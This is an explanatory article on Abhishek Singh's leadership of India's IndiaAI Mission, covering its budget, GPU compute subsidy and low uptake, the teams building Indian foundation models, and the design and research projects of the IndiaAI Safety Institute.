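# Abhishek Singh on the IndiaAI Mission and India's AI Safety Institute

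## Who Abhishek Singh is and what the IndiaAI Mission does

Abhishek Singh is an Indian civil servant who headed the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's national programme for artificial intelligence, until an order of 31 March 2026 moved him to another agency. Under him, the Mission signed up suppliers of computing power and chose teams to build Indian AI models, and his minister announced a national AI safety institute. Near the end of his tenure, from 16 to 21 February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 (Nidhi Singh and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, 2026). Abhishek Singh now runs the National Testing Agency, which holds India's main university entrance examinations, according to Hindustan Times' *NTA aims to export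 Indian exam system as global ‘digital public good’* (14 September 2026).

Singh belongs to the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the corps of generalist officers who fill most of the senior posts in India's central and state governments. Each officer joins the cadre of a particular state, and the central government borrows officers from these cadres for fixed terms. Singh joined in 1995 in the cadre of Nagaland, a small state in the north-east. He has two engineering degrees from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and a master's in public administration from Harvard. Elets eGov's profile *Abhishek Singh* lists law and order, disaster response, elections and the polio vaccination drive among his early duties in Uttar Pradesh and Nagaland. He then served as an executive director of the Food Corporation of India, responsible for IT, engineering and storage. From 2017 to 2019 he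 served in Nagaland again as Principal Secretary to the Chief Minister and Home Commissioner, among other posts.

On 2 October 2019, Singh began what he called his second stint at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), according to Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle*. Over the next five years he headed, at various times, most of the bodies through which the central government builds its digital services, including MyGov, a website for consulting citizens; the National e-Governance Division; the Digital India Corporation, a state company under the ministry; and Karmayogi Bharat, which trains civil servants online. By July 2024 he was an Additional Secretary at MeitY. A biography at the conference series SEMICON India lists his responsibilities as AI, emerging technologies, cyber security and digital skilling.

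The documents give only a rough range for when he took over the Mission. In July 2024 the Mission's own website, IndiaAI (2024), called him only Additional Secretary. In August he was already speaking for the Mission's tender for computing power, again as Additional Secretary, in The Pioneer's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers*. An order of 28 October from the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet (2024), which controls senior postings, extended his term at the ministry without mentioning the Mission. That omission is weak evidence that he was not yet running it, because Elets eGov describes the Mission as an "additional charge", a second job that an officer does on top of his formal post, and an order extending the main posting had no need to list it. He held the title of CEO by 30 January 2025 at the latest, when a MeitY press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT,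 Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), listed him as "CEO, IndiaAI".

In 2025 he took on a third job as Director General of the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the agency that runs much of the central government's computing. He was leading both NIC and the IndiaAI Mission by 2 September, when Priyadarshini (2025), in *India’s Abhishek Singh Named in TIME100 AI 2025 for Leading IndiaAI Mission*, reported his place on TIME magazine's list of influential people in AI. For at least his last seven months at the Mission, then, he held both posts while also serving as one of the ministry's senior officials. Tech Observer's statement that he led India's AI and digital governance push "for six years" is fair to his career as a whole, but the Mission was barely two years old when he left.

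### The Mission and its money

The Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the time). According to the official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the mission is the job of IndiaAI, an "Independent Business Division" of the Digital India Corporation. Singh had earlier run the whole company, but as chief executive of IndiaAI he headed only that division, with Kavita Bhatia under him as chief operating officer. Other officials ran the company.

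The Mission has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. The allocations listed below come from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to Parliament dated 20 December 2024. In the list, a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most of the calculation when a developer trains or runs an AI model. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses.

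| Pillar | Purpose | Crore rupees | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Give start-ups and researchers access to 10,000 or more GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Develop Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Provide funding to AI start-ups from idea to market | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Pay for fellowships, courses and training labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
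| Application Development Initiative | Support AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Offer non-personal data for AI work in one place | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Develop tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

More than four-fifths of the money goes to chips, models and start-ups. Safe & Trusted AI gets about a fifth of what the ministry set aside for overheads and contingency. Its small share partly reflects prices, since a research grant to a university costs far less than a data centre full of GPUs. The figures also date from six weeks before the announcement of the safety institute that now sits under this pillar. (An AI safety institute is a body, usually set up or backed by a government, that studies the risks of AI systems and tests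 them.) Still, the proportions are a fair guide to the Cabinet's focus on capacity in March 2024. Singh discussed the budget as seed funding in an interview with Gupta for *Sector-driven model to guide India’s AI rules*, and the article presents the Mission as a catalyst for much larger private investment.

The first two pillars have moved fastest, by the government's count. Its press office, PIB, reported 38,000 GPUs in a December 2025 summary, against an initial target of 10,000, and the ministry has picked twelve teams to build models.

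Progress on the other pillars is harder to judge because the headline numbers and the detailed ones do not always agree. In June, Asianet Newsable (2026), citing the ministry, reported that more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students were receiving support under FutureSkills. A government restatement published the same year on the public information portal Vikaspedia lists 686 fellowships awarded nationwide, across 178 institutions. The larger figures may include places that the Mission has approved but not filled, or support other than fellowships, but neither text explains the difference. The smaller figure is also modest compared with the ministry's plan. In December 2024, the ministry told Parliament that 900 fellowships a year were going to bachelor's and master's students in technology alone.

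Far fewer training labs have also been set up than planned. Asianet Newsable reports that 27 have been established and 543 more "identified", and Vikaspedia describes those 543 as approved for establishment.

The June list also has thirty applications marked "approved". Vikaspedia gives a comparable number for the Mission's first innovation challenge, which opened in August 2024 and drew 900 entries in fields such as health care and farming. The Mission shortlisted 30 solutions for pilot projects and later chose five teams for national deployment. Pilots in several states were still running. Tools from other contests have got further into daily use. One contest produced a tool for sorting cybercrime complaints that is now part of the systems of the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. Another was for software that compares photographs to catch impostors and duplicate candidates in public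 examinations, and two of its teams have begun work at the commission that recruits India's civil servants.

Startup Financing, which has nearly a fifth of the budget, is the exception. In December 2024 the ministry could report only rounds of consultation on how the scheme should work, and the June 2026 list of achievements gives no figure for the scheme.

### Who decides, and whose views Singh gives

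Singh had less power than "India's AI chief", as newspapers often called him, suggests. The Cabinet set the Mission's budget and its seven pillars. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is responsible for AI policy. He also holds the railways and the information and broadcasting portfolios, and a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, assists him. The Secretary, the top civil servant in an Indian ministry, ranks below the ministers and one step above an Additional Secretary. MeitY's Secretary has been S. Krishnan, who is six batches senior to Singh. The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet (2023) named Krishnan to the post in an order of 31 August 2023.

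Official accounts of the Mission's main events follow this order closely. On 30 January 2025, Vaishnaw announced the supply of GPUs, the call for proposals to build Indian models and the safety institute; the release lists Singh among the officials present. That November, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the ministry's AI Governance Guidelines. Digital India's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* lists Krishnan first and Singh second among the others present. Krishnan chaired a press conference on the plans for the summit, and Singh attended it, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*.

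Singh ran the programme and explained it, and the explaining made him well known. He gave interviews to Indian and foreign outlets on the price of computing, regulation and the plans for Indian models. Shortly before the summit, Mehta (2026), in *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta*, introduced him as outlining "the country's vision", which describes most of what he said in public well. The conduct rules of his service forbid officers to criticise government policy in public, so he could be expected to agree with his minister there, whatever he thought in private.

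His statements are therefore good evidence of what the government intended and the reasons it wanted to give, but much weaker evidence of his personal opinions. They cannot confirm the ministry's figures because they rely on them. Krishnan also cites 38,000 GPUs for the Mission in Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission building inclusive AI ecosystem for societal impact*, but when both men cite a number, it comes from the same source.

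Some of Singh's own views still show, mostly in what he emphasises and the examples he chooses. Deccan Herald's *Who are persons of Indian origin in TIME's 2025 list* reports that in TIME's profile he focused on the 500 million Indians with poor access to online services. He wants to reach them through voice technology, so that a farmer could call a toll-free number and ask what to do about a crop. Indian Masterminds also quotes him as saying that in thirty years he had not seen a government project move so fast. He may well be sincere, but he was judging a programme he manages.

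### Transfer and succession

On 31 March 2026 the Appointments Committee appointed Singh Director General of the National Testing Agency, which is under the Ministry of Education. The agency had been in trouble since 2024, when allegations that the medical college entrance exam had been leaked led to student protests, petitions to the Supreme Court and a federal criminal investigation. To appoint him, the government temporarily raised the post to the rank and pay of Secretary, one grade above his previous post.

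Business Today (2026) noted that the transfer came a month after the summit, which had drawn criticism for logistical lapses and security problems, and other outlets made the same connection. Tech Observer reported that no official document the media had seen tied the move to those problems, and the order also moved several other senior officials. *Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency* (2026) mentions that the government had cleared him in February for posts at Secretary rank. His extension of October 2024 was due to run out on 20 June 2026, so he left MeitY less than twelve weeks before his approved term there would have ended. Both facts bear on the timing, but neither explains why the committee chose that date or that agency.

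The order named no successor, and the Mission had no chief executive for about two months. On 2 June 2026 Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported that Saurabh Vijay had been appointed. Vijay is a 1998-batch IAS officer who had managed public spending in Maharashtra's finance department. The Mission announced on 5 June that he and a new chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, had joined. Like Singh, Vijay runs the Mission as an additional charge. He remains chief executive of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which issues the Aadhaar identity number to India's residents. A different officer, Priyank Bharti, took over the National Informatics Centre and now also heads the Online Gaming Authority.

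## Providing computing power and getting Indian models built

Singh told Chintapali in April 2025 that building a foundation model came "first and foremost" for the Mission and that making computing power available was another priority (*Building India's AI Future*, 2025). The two are linked because training a large model uses thousands of GPUs for months, and few Indian start-ups or universities could pay for that at market prices.

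### How the compute scheme works

Private companies own the GPUs in the scheme. In August 2024 the Mission invited them to apply for empanelment, which is government approval to supply users at agreed prices. By the closing date in November, 19 had bid, according to Lok Sabha's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a ministerial answer to the lower house of Parliament. Bidders quote an hourly price for each type of chip, and officials call the lowest quote L1. The successful companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, buy the chips and run them in data centres. Start-ups, small firms, researchers and government bodies apply for GPU time through an online portal. The government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill.

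The personal website veda.ng reproduces the government's price table of May 2025, in which the lowest bid for the Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers use for training, is 153 rupees an hour. Taking off 40% leaves 92 rupees, the price that the government gave in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The better-known figure of 65 rupees is an average across all the chips, including much cheaper ones such as Intel's Gaudi 2, so a team that wants to train a large model should expect to pay more than that. Even 92 rupees is well below the price of computing abroad, which Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* put at 2.30 to 3 dollars an hour in early 2025, or roughly 200 to 260 rupees.

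In March 2026, in Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, Singh explained why the government chose to subsidise users. He said computing infrastructure is very expensive, so the government encouraged companies to invest in it and gave its own money to the users. With a state facility, the government would have had to buy the chips before anyone had booked time on them and replace them as they aged, a risk that the companies took on under the subsidy.

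The reported number of GPUs grew quickly. The first round of bids brought in 18,693 in January 2025, well above the Mission's target. Of these, 12,896 were H100s. The total passed 34,000 in May, according to PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and had reached 38,231 by March 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parliament reported by IANS (2026). Singh rounded this up to "almost 40,000".

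These totals count chips that companies have agreed to supply, which may not be running yet. When Singh met the suppliers in June 2025 to review progress, they had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs then approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. At the February 2026 summit, Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks", according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*. In October the ministry was still holding a bidding round for 10,000 GPUs.

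### How much of the capacity people use

By July 2026 the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The ministry gave Parliament the same figure in August. At 65 rupees an hour, those hours are worth about 61 crore rupees. A fleet of 38,000 GPUs running day and night provides about 333 million hours a year, so it could supply all the sanctioned hours in about ten days, or 2.8% of the year.

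The count almost certainly leaves out the teams building foundation models. One of them, the start-up Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s for six months, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI*. That comes to about 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. The March answer to Parliament also suggests this, since it divided the 190 projects approved by then by type of user, including 78 from government bodies and 46 from start-ups and small firms, and dealt with the model teams separately.

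If the count does leave them out, ordinary users have asked for very little and the model builders account for most of the demand. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that more than 85% of over 1,100 crore rupees in compute subsidies went to developers of Indian generative models. At about 140 rupees an hour, roughly the lowest bid for an H100, that share would buy some 67 million hours, a fifth of the fleet's capacity for a year. Takshashila describes the money as disbursed, but some of it must still have been unpaid, because its own table shows the whole Mission spending 19 crore in 2024–25 and expecting to spend 800 crore in 2025–26.

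If the count includes the model teams, the fleet has been almost idle, and Sarvam cannot have received the hours the press reported.

Other evidence also suggests low use. Veda.ng cites an Economic Times report on an IndiaAI letter to suppliers, which said that of the 33,099 GPUs suppliers had committed, the Mission had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418. The ministry has not confirmed these figures, but in October 2026 a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026): "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

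Users seem to face bigger obstacles than price. *India's AI compute race*, by Akshita Singh, draws on interviews in June 2026 with people who use or advise on the scheme. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, complained that leases are limited to seven days, which makes it risky to start a long job such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a task). Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the chips are better suited to running finished models than to training the largest ones. He also worried that handing out hours first come, first served would favour institutions that are good at writing proposals.

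The Mission has too few chips for everyone who wants to train a large model. Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products* counts 43 proposals for large language models that would each need at least 2,000 GPUs. Together they would need at least 86,000, over twice the fleet. Some chips can still sit idle, because the Mission approves only a few of these teams and smaller users do not use all the remaining chips.

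The ministry responded in October by changing the terms. It will probably encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. In the new round, it will also buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate the hours to users as they apply. This reverses part of the design Singh defended, since the government will now pay for chips even when nobody is using them. The ministry has also ordered a machine for a state data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

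### Choosing the teams

Applicants to the January 2025 call for proposals had to set out their technical approach, data sources, team and milestones. Expert committees judged the proposals, and a project committee at the Mission approved the computing time. Of 506 proposals, about one in forty succeeded. The ministry picked Sarvam in April 2025 and Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI in May. Aryan reported in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* that it picked eight more in September, including Fractal Analytics and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay.

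By July 2026 the ministry counted 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones. The 12 large models are not necessarily those of the original 12 teams, because the ministry had chosen some of the September group to build small models for particular sectors.

The winners keep the intellectual property in their models. They also get better terms than other users. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying that the government covers all of their computing costs. Sarvam's reported subsidy was lower, at 98.68 crore rupees on a bill of 246.71 crore, which is the ordinary 40%. The government may have provided the rest in another form. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that it is to receive a small share of the company through convertible instruments tied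 to the government's computing support.

BharatGen has received far more, between 900 and 988.6 crore by Sachdeva's account. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Akshita Singh that he favours concentrating support this way because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately in frontier models. Sachdeva worries that it shuts out smaller institutions, but the ministry has not published the data on applicants needed to check this.

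### What they released

Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket presented models at the February summit, and two more launches came after Singh left. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam AI | February 2026 | 32 billion | Text in 22 Indian languages |
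| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam AI | February 2026 | 106 billion | Reasoning, mathematics, code |
| Param2 | BharatGen | February 2026 | 17 billion | Text in 22 Indian languages |
| Vachana | Gnani AI | February 2026 | – | Speech |
| Varya | Avataar.ai | June 2026 | 14 billion | Video |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot Artificial Intelligence | November 2026 | – | Text; speech in English and ten Indian languages |

Despite BharatGen's ample funding, its Param2 model is about a sixth the size of Sarvam's larger model. The consortium describes Param2 as a step towards a model with a trillion parameters.

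Varya's selling point is its low cost. Its maker's chief executive said in The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) that it produces a video in 4 processing steps, compared with 50 for other models, and that 100 rupees buys 211 seconds of footage. He put the gain over other models at both 10 times and 27 times, and neither figure measures video quality.

IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes the developer of Chariot-1 as one of the first four teams that the Mission chose. The developer's name matches none of those four, so it is presumably Soket or Gan AI under a new name. The most interesting idea in Chariot-1 is a shared alphabet that maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 letters. Language models read text in short pieces called tokens, and the usual methods split Indian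 scripts into many small tokens, so each sentence takes more computing power to process. With the shared alphabet, Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's method. Words that sound alike in two languages are also spelled alike, so the model can apply what it learns in one language to the other. The team reports a gain of 5 to 8% on Indian languages for the same computing power.

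### Do Indian models beat OpenAI's and Google's?

In the Swissnex interview, Singh said that models trained from scratch on Indian languages, such as Sarvam's, were outperforming OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini "on certain multilingual benchmarks".

The published scores support a narrow version of this claim. Sarvam 105B scored 90.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; 98.6 on Math500, a set of mathematics problems; and 71.7 on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. Sachdeva compares these results with those of models of similar size, including GPT-OSS-120B, and finds that Sarvam matches or beats them on several measures. GPT-OSS-120B is a model that OpenAI gives away, and the company's flagship models are stronger. These tests also have little to do with Indian languages.

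For Indian languages, the main published result is a preference test in which judges chose the Sarvam models' answers over competitors' about 90% of the time. Such a test can show that a model writes more natural Tamil or Bengali, but it is much less informative about whether the model reasons better, and the result depends heavily on which competitors the developer picks. Singh qualifies his claim with the word "certain," which is important here, but the official version in Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* is more careful. According to that version, Indian models beat leading ones in some cases on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. That is plausible, since foreign developers have had less reason to train their models to read scanned forms in Indian scripts.

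### Languages, dependence and the argument over data

Singh's case for Indian models begins with the shortage of text in Indian languages. He told Swissnex that English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles, while Hindi Wikipedia has 150,000 to 200,000 and some other Indian languages have only a few thousand. Models trained mainly on the web will therefore work poorly in those languages unless someone collects more data. He pointed to Bhashini, the government's translation and speech project, which asked native speakers to contribute samples of their languages.

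The government also wants Indian models so that the country depends less on foreign technology. A foreign company cannot withdraw an Indian model, but the teams building them all still train on imported hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Singh acknowledged that Nvidia controls much of the market, but he took some comfort in the fact that no one company or country controls the whole supply chain, since Nvidia needs TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips and TSMC needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This is less reassuring for India, which makes none of these products and would lose its supply if there were a break at any of the three companies.

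In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), the physicist and columnist Nishant Sahdev uses the language argument to criticise the Mission's budget. Compute gets 44% of the budget, about 23 times the share of the datasets platform. Sahdev argues that computing will get cheaper whether or not India spends money on it, while data in Indian languages is getting scarcer because machine-written text is filling the web, privacy law is making collection more expensive, and the last fluent speakers of some languages are dying. He would keep the compute subsidy but spend any additional money on recordings and digitising archives. Subbarao agrees about the imbalance, telling Akshita Singh that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for having too little Indian-language text.

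The budget shares make the neglect look somewhat worse than it is. Data work, like safety research, is cheap next to a data centre, and Bhashini's data work is separate from the Mission's datasets pillar. That pillar's platform, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets in February 2026, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). But it had recorded only 26,000 downloads by the previous December, so a larger catalogue may not be what developers need. Money is also tighter than the five-year plan suggests. The government cut the Mission's 2025–26 budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore and gave it 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Sahdev expects such cuts to hit slow, unglamorous data work first, but the ministry does not publish the spending by pillar that would show whether they have.

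His premise about prices holds up less well. The lowest bids for an H100 in May 2025 were 153 rupees an hour on demand and 134 for a month's booking. In October 2026 Business Standard still gave the price as around 140. Tender prices move slowly and may lag behind the market, but these have not collapsed, and in June Kate was warning that sudden increases were hurting start-ups with fixed-price contracts. Sahdev's claim is strictly about the cost of reaching a given level of ability, which also falls when software improves, as Chariot's results illustrate. That helps a team that wants last year's abilities, but a team trying to catch the leaders cannot wait for chips to get cheaper, because the leaders keep improving. The better part of his argument does not depend on prices. India can still rent GPUs in 2030, but by then some of the speakers it could record now will have died.

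### Adoption and the distance to the leading models

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that success should be measured by whether India has an industry of firms that build, run and apply models, not by the number of companies selected or the amount of computing allocated. Hours used would be a better measure of the compute scheme than GPUs promised, but the ministry regularly reports hours sanctioned. Sachdeva found little evidence of large-scale adoption of the models in government or business in early 2026, when the models were still new.

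Demand for Indian models seems to have still been limited in November 2026, when Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs several companies' models on computers in India. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reported anger that some of the models were Chinese. Offering them is defensible, because a Chinese model whose weights are public can run in an Indian data centre without sending any data to China, and a company has to sell what customers want. But the Mission gave Sarvam its GPUs so that Indian customers would have an Indian model, and Sarvam evidently did not expect to earn enough from that model alone.

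Singh told Swissnex that India was "a bit behind" the United States and China and would catch up. The published results suggest a wider gap. Varya's and Chariot-1's makers compared their models on cost and efficiency. Sarvam's strongest general results put its larger model level with GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In November 2026, by that measure, the best Indian language model with published scores was about as good as a free American one from fifteen months earlier.

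## Setting up the IndiaAI Safety Institute

The plan that the Cabinet approved in March 2024 gave the Mission a small pillar for safe and trusted AI. During that year, policy researchers and the ministry both took up the idea of building an institute on that pillar. India had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and joined a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in 2024. In an early case for an Indian institute, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that both texts support such institutes. Carnegie expected companies to back the idea, because a country that can test AI systems itself has less need for burdensome rules.

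In September, Chaudhuri (2024) offered "loose thoughts" on the institute's form in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, after talks with people in industry, government and civil society. He began by observing that India rarely does things the way it "ought" to. According to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute Key Considerations for a Critical Initiative*, India had the chance to run the first such institute in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries.

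### From consultation to announcement

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology held its own consultation with industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes the meeting but does not date it or name the attendees. The text is a reply to Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house of Parliament, who had asked whether the government saw the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator" and whether it had decided how to select the members.

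Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied on 20 December 2024 but answered neither question. He described India's place in international AI rankings, the tender for GPUs and the plans for training labs. He discussed the institute only in his last paragraph, where he mentioned the consultation.

The institute became official policy six weeks later, when Vaishnaw announced it on 30 January 2025. The ministry's press release is dated the same day, and IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) followed the next day.

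The minister publicly made the decision, and Singh, who was present, had to carry it out because IndiaAI was to "incubate" the institute, invite partners and manage the research grants. He may well have shaped the plan beforehand, as senior civil servants usually do, but neither official account identifies who drafted it.

### How the hub and its partners are meant to work

On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI published a call for partners, which also set out the institute's mandate. The institute is to:

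- carry out research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- write frameworks, guidelines and protocols for governing AI in India
- lead training and awareness programmes
- strengthen the country's preparedness for next-generation AI systems

The mandate gives the institute no power to demand a test, inspect a company or hold back a release. In practice the institute is therefore an adviser, which answers O'Brien's first question. This fits Singh's position that existing sector regulators should deal with any harm AI causes.

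Most of the institute's work is to happen outside its central hub. Universities, research bodies, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could apply to become partners if they had expertise in AI and the infrastructure to use it. Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" on its own premises. The hub assigns work to the cells according to their expertise and the areas they offered to cover, and can change the assignments as new problems come up.

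Applications were due by 9 June, and IndiaAI later extended the deadline to 9 July. Three months after that, Singh described the result at a conference at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Madras. According to PTI's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI*, he said the spokes were academic and research institutions, industry partners and civil society organisations. He names no specific organisation in the report. PTI's text gives the hub as "India AI vision", presumably a mishearing of "IndiaAI Mission" or "IndiaAI division".

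This design makes sense because India's AI researchers already work in universities and companies, and a new central laboratory would have to hire them away, probably on government pay. Singh made a similar point in a session at the February 2026 summit, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). He said that limited expertise existed in some institutions, such as the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, which Balaraman Ravindran heads. The problem was to give more people access to its tools and studies.

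Language is the other strong argument. Singh noted that developers test most models on benchmarks mostly in English, while India has 22 official languages and many dialects. Translating an English test does not solve this. At the same session, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, where a pregnant woman whose waters have broken says something that translates literally as "I have thrown away water". A health chatbot that misses the meaning will not send her to a clinic. Researchers who speak the language are much more likely to think of testing for that, and no single office in Delhi could employ enough of them to cover every Indian language.

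The design's weakness is that a cell's staff already have other jobs. A professor who runs one also teaches, supervises students and looks for grants. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, consider India's guidelines well drawn up but want experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Their criticism deserves attention because Ravindran runs the centre that Singh cited as an example of existing expertise. Independence is also a problem because companies can be partners, so the hub would have to ensure that none of them tests its own product or a competitor's.

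A network of cells is also poorly suited to testing the most capable models. A developer that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model has to trust them with trade secrets and sometimes with dangerous capabilities, so it will more readily sign an agreement with one secure government body than with a dozen campuses. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the summit session that evaluation "assumes access", and that many of his colleagues had to test models from the outside. He also said that researchers in developing countries lacked the computing power for such work. India has less of a problem with computing power because the Mission already subsidises GPU time, but that does not give evaluators access to closed models, which run only on their owners' computers.

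### The research projects and their budget

The work the government can show so far consists of thirteen research projects under the safety pillar. The ministry had selected eight by December 2024. It chose the other five from more than 400 proposals in a second round, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). In the table, TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, and IIIT stands for Indian Institute of Information Technology.

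| Round | Theme | Institutions | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Unlearning in generative foundation models |
| 1 | Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Artificial data to reduce bias in datasets |
| 1 | Bias | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Bias in health care systems |
| 1 | Explainable AI | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable and private AI for security |
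| 1 | Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Privacy-preserving machine learning |
| 1 | Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Tools for assessing a model's fairness |
| 1 | Auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source auditing toolkit |
| 1 | Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Track-LLM, risk assessment for language models |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, detection and governance |
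| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic service | AI Vishleshak, for recordings and signatures |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur | Real-time detection of fake voices |
| 2 | Bias | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Gender bias in agricultural language models |
| 2 | Penetration testing | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, security tests for generative AI |

Machine unlearning aims to remove specific information, such as a person's private details, from a trained model. Each document in the training data slightly changes a very large number of parameters, so an engineer can't just delete it from the model. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that document, which can take months of GPU time for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing parameters until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The result is hard to check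 because a model may stop giving out an address when asked directly but still reveal it when the question is worded differently.

Three of the five projects in the second round deal with deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. IIT Kharagpur's detector is meant to work in real time, so on a phone call it would have to recognise a synthetic voice while the caller is still talking. IIT Mandi's partner is a state forensic service. The service's findings may be used in court, which is presumably why the project's title mentions explainability. The title also mentions "domain generalization", meaning that the detector should catch fakes from programs not represented in its training data. Detectors often fail at this because they learn the quirks of the generators they were trained on.

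Digital Futures Lab and Karya are studying whether language models that advise farmers treat women worse, and plan to publish a benchmark that others can use. One simple way to test for this is to ask the same question about seeds or credit as a man and as a woman, then compare the answers. A benchmark that scores only text would miss some harms. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub warned the summit session that a farming service with a male voice, however good its advice, could make matters worse in places with a lot of violence against women.

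These are all reasonable things to study, but they are weak evidence that the institute works. IndiaAI opened the second call on 10 December 2024, seven weeks before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so both rounds began before it existed. The second call also invited work on watermarking and risk assessment, but the government lists none of the five winners under either theme.

Money is an obvious constraint, since the safety pillar's 20.46 crore rupees (about 2.5 million dollars) have to last five years. Sarvam's reported computing subsidy alone was nearly five times as large. If the pillar spent everything on the thirteen projects, each would get about 1.6 crore (roughly 190,000 dollars), enough to pay for a few researchers at an Indian university, but nothing would be left for the hub, the partners' cells or the training programmes. The government may have added money for the institute,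 though neither the announcement nor the call for partners mentions any.

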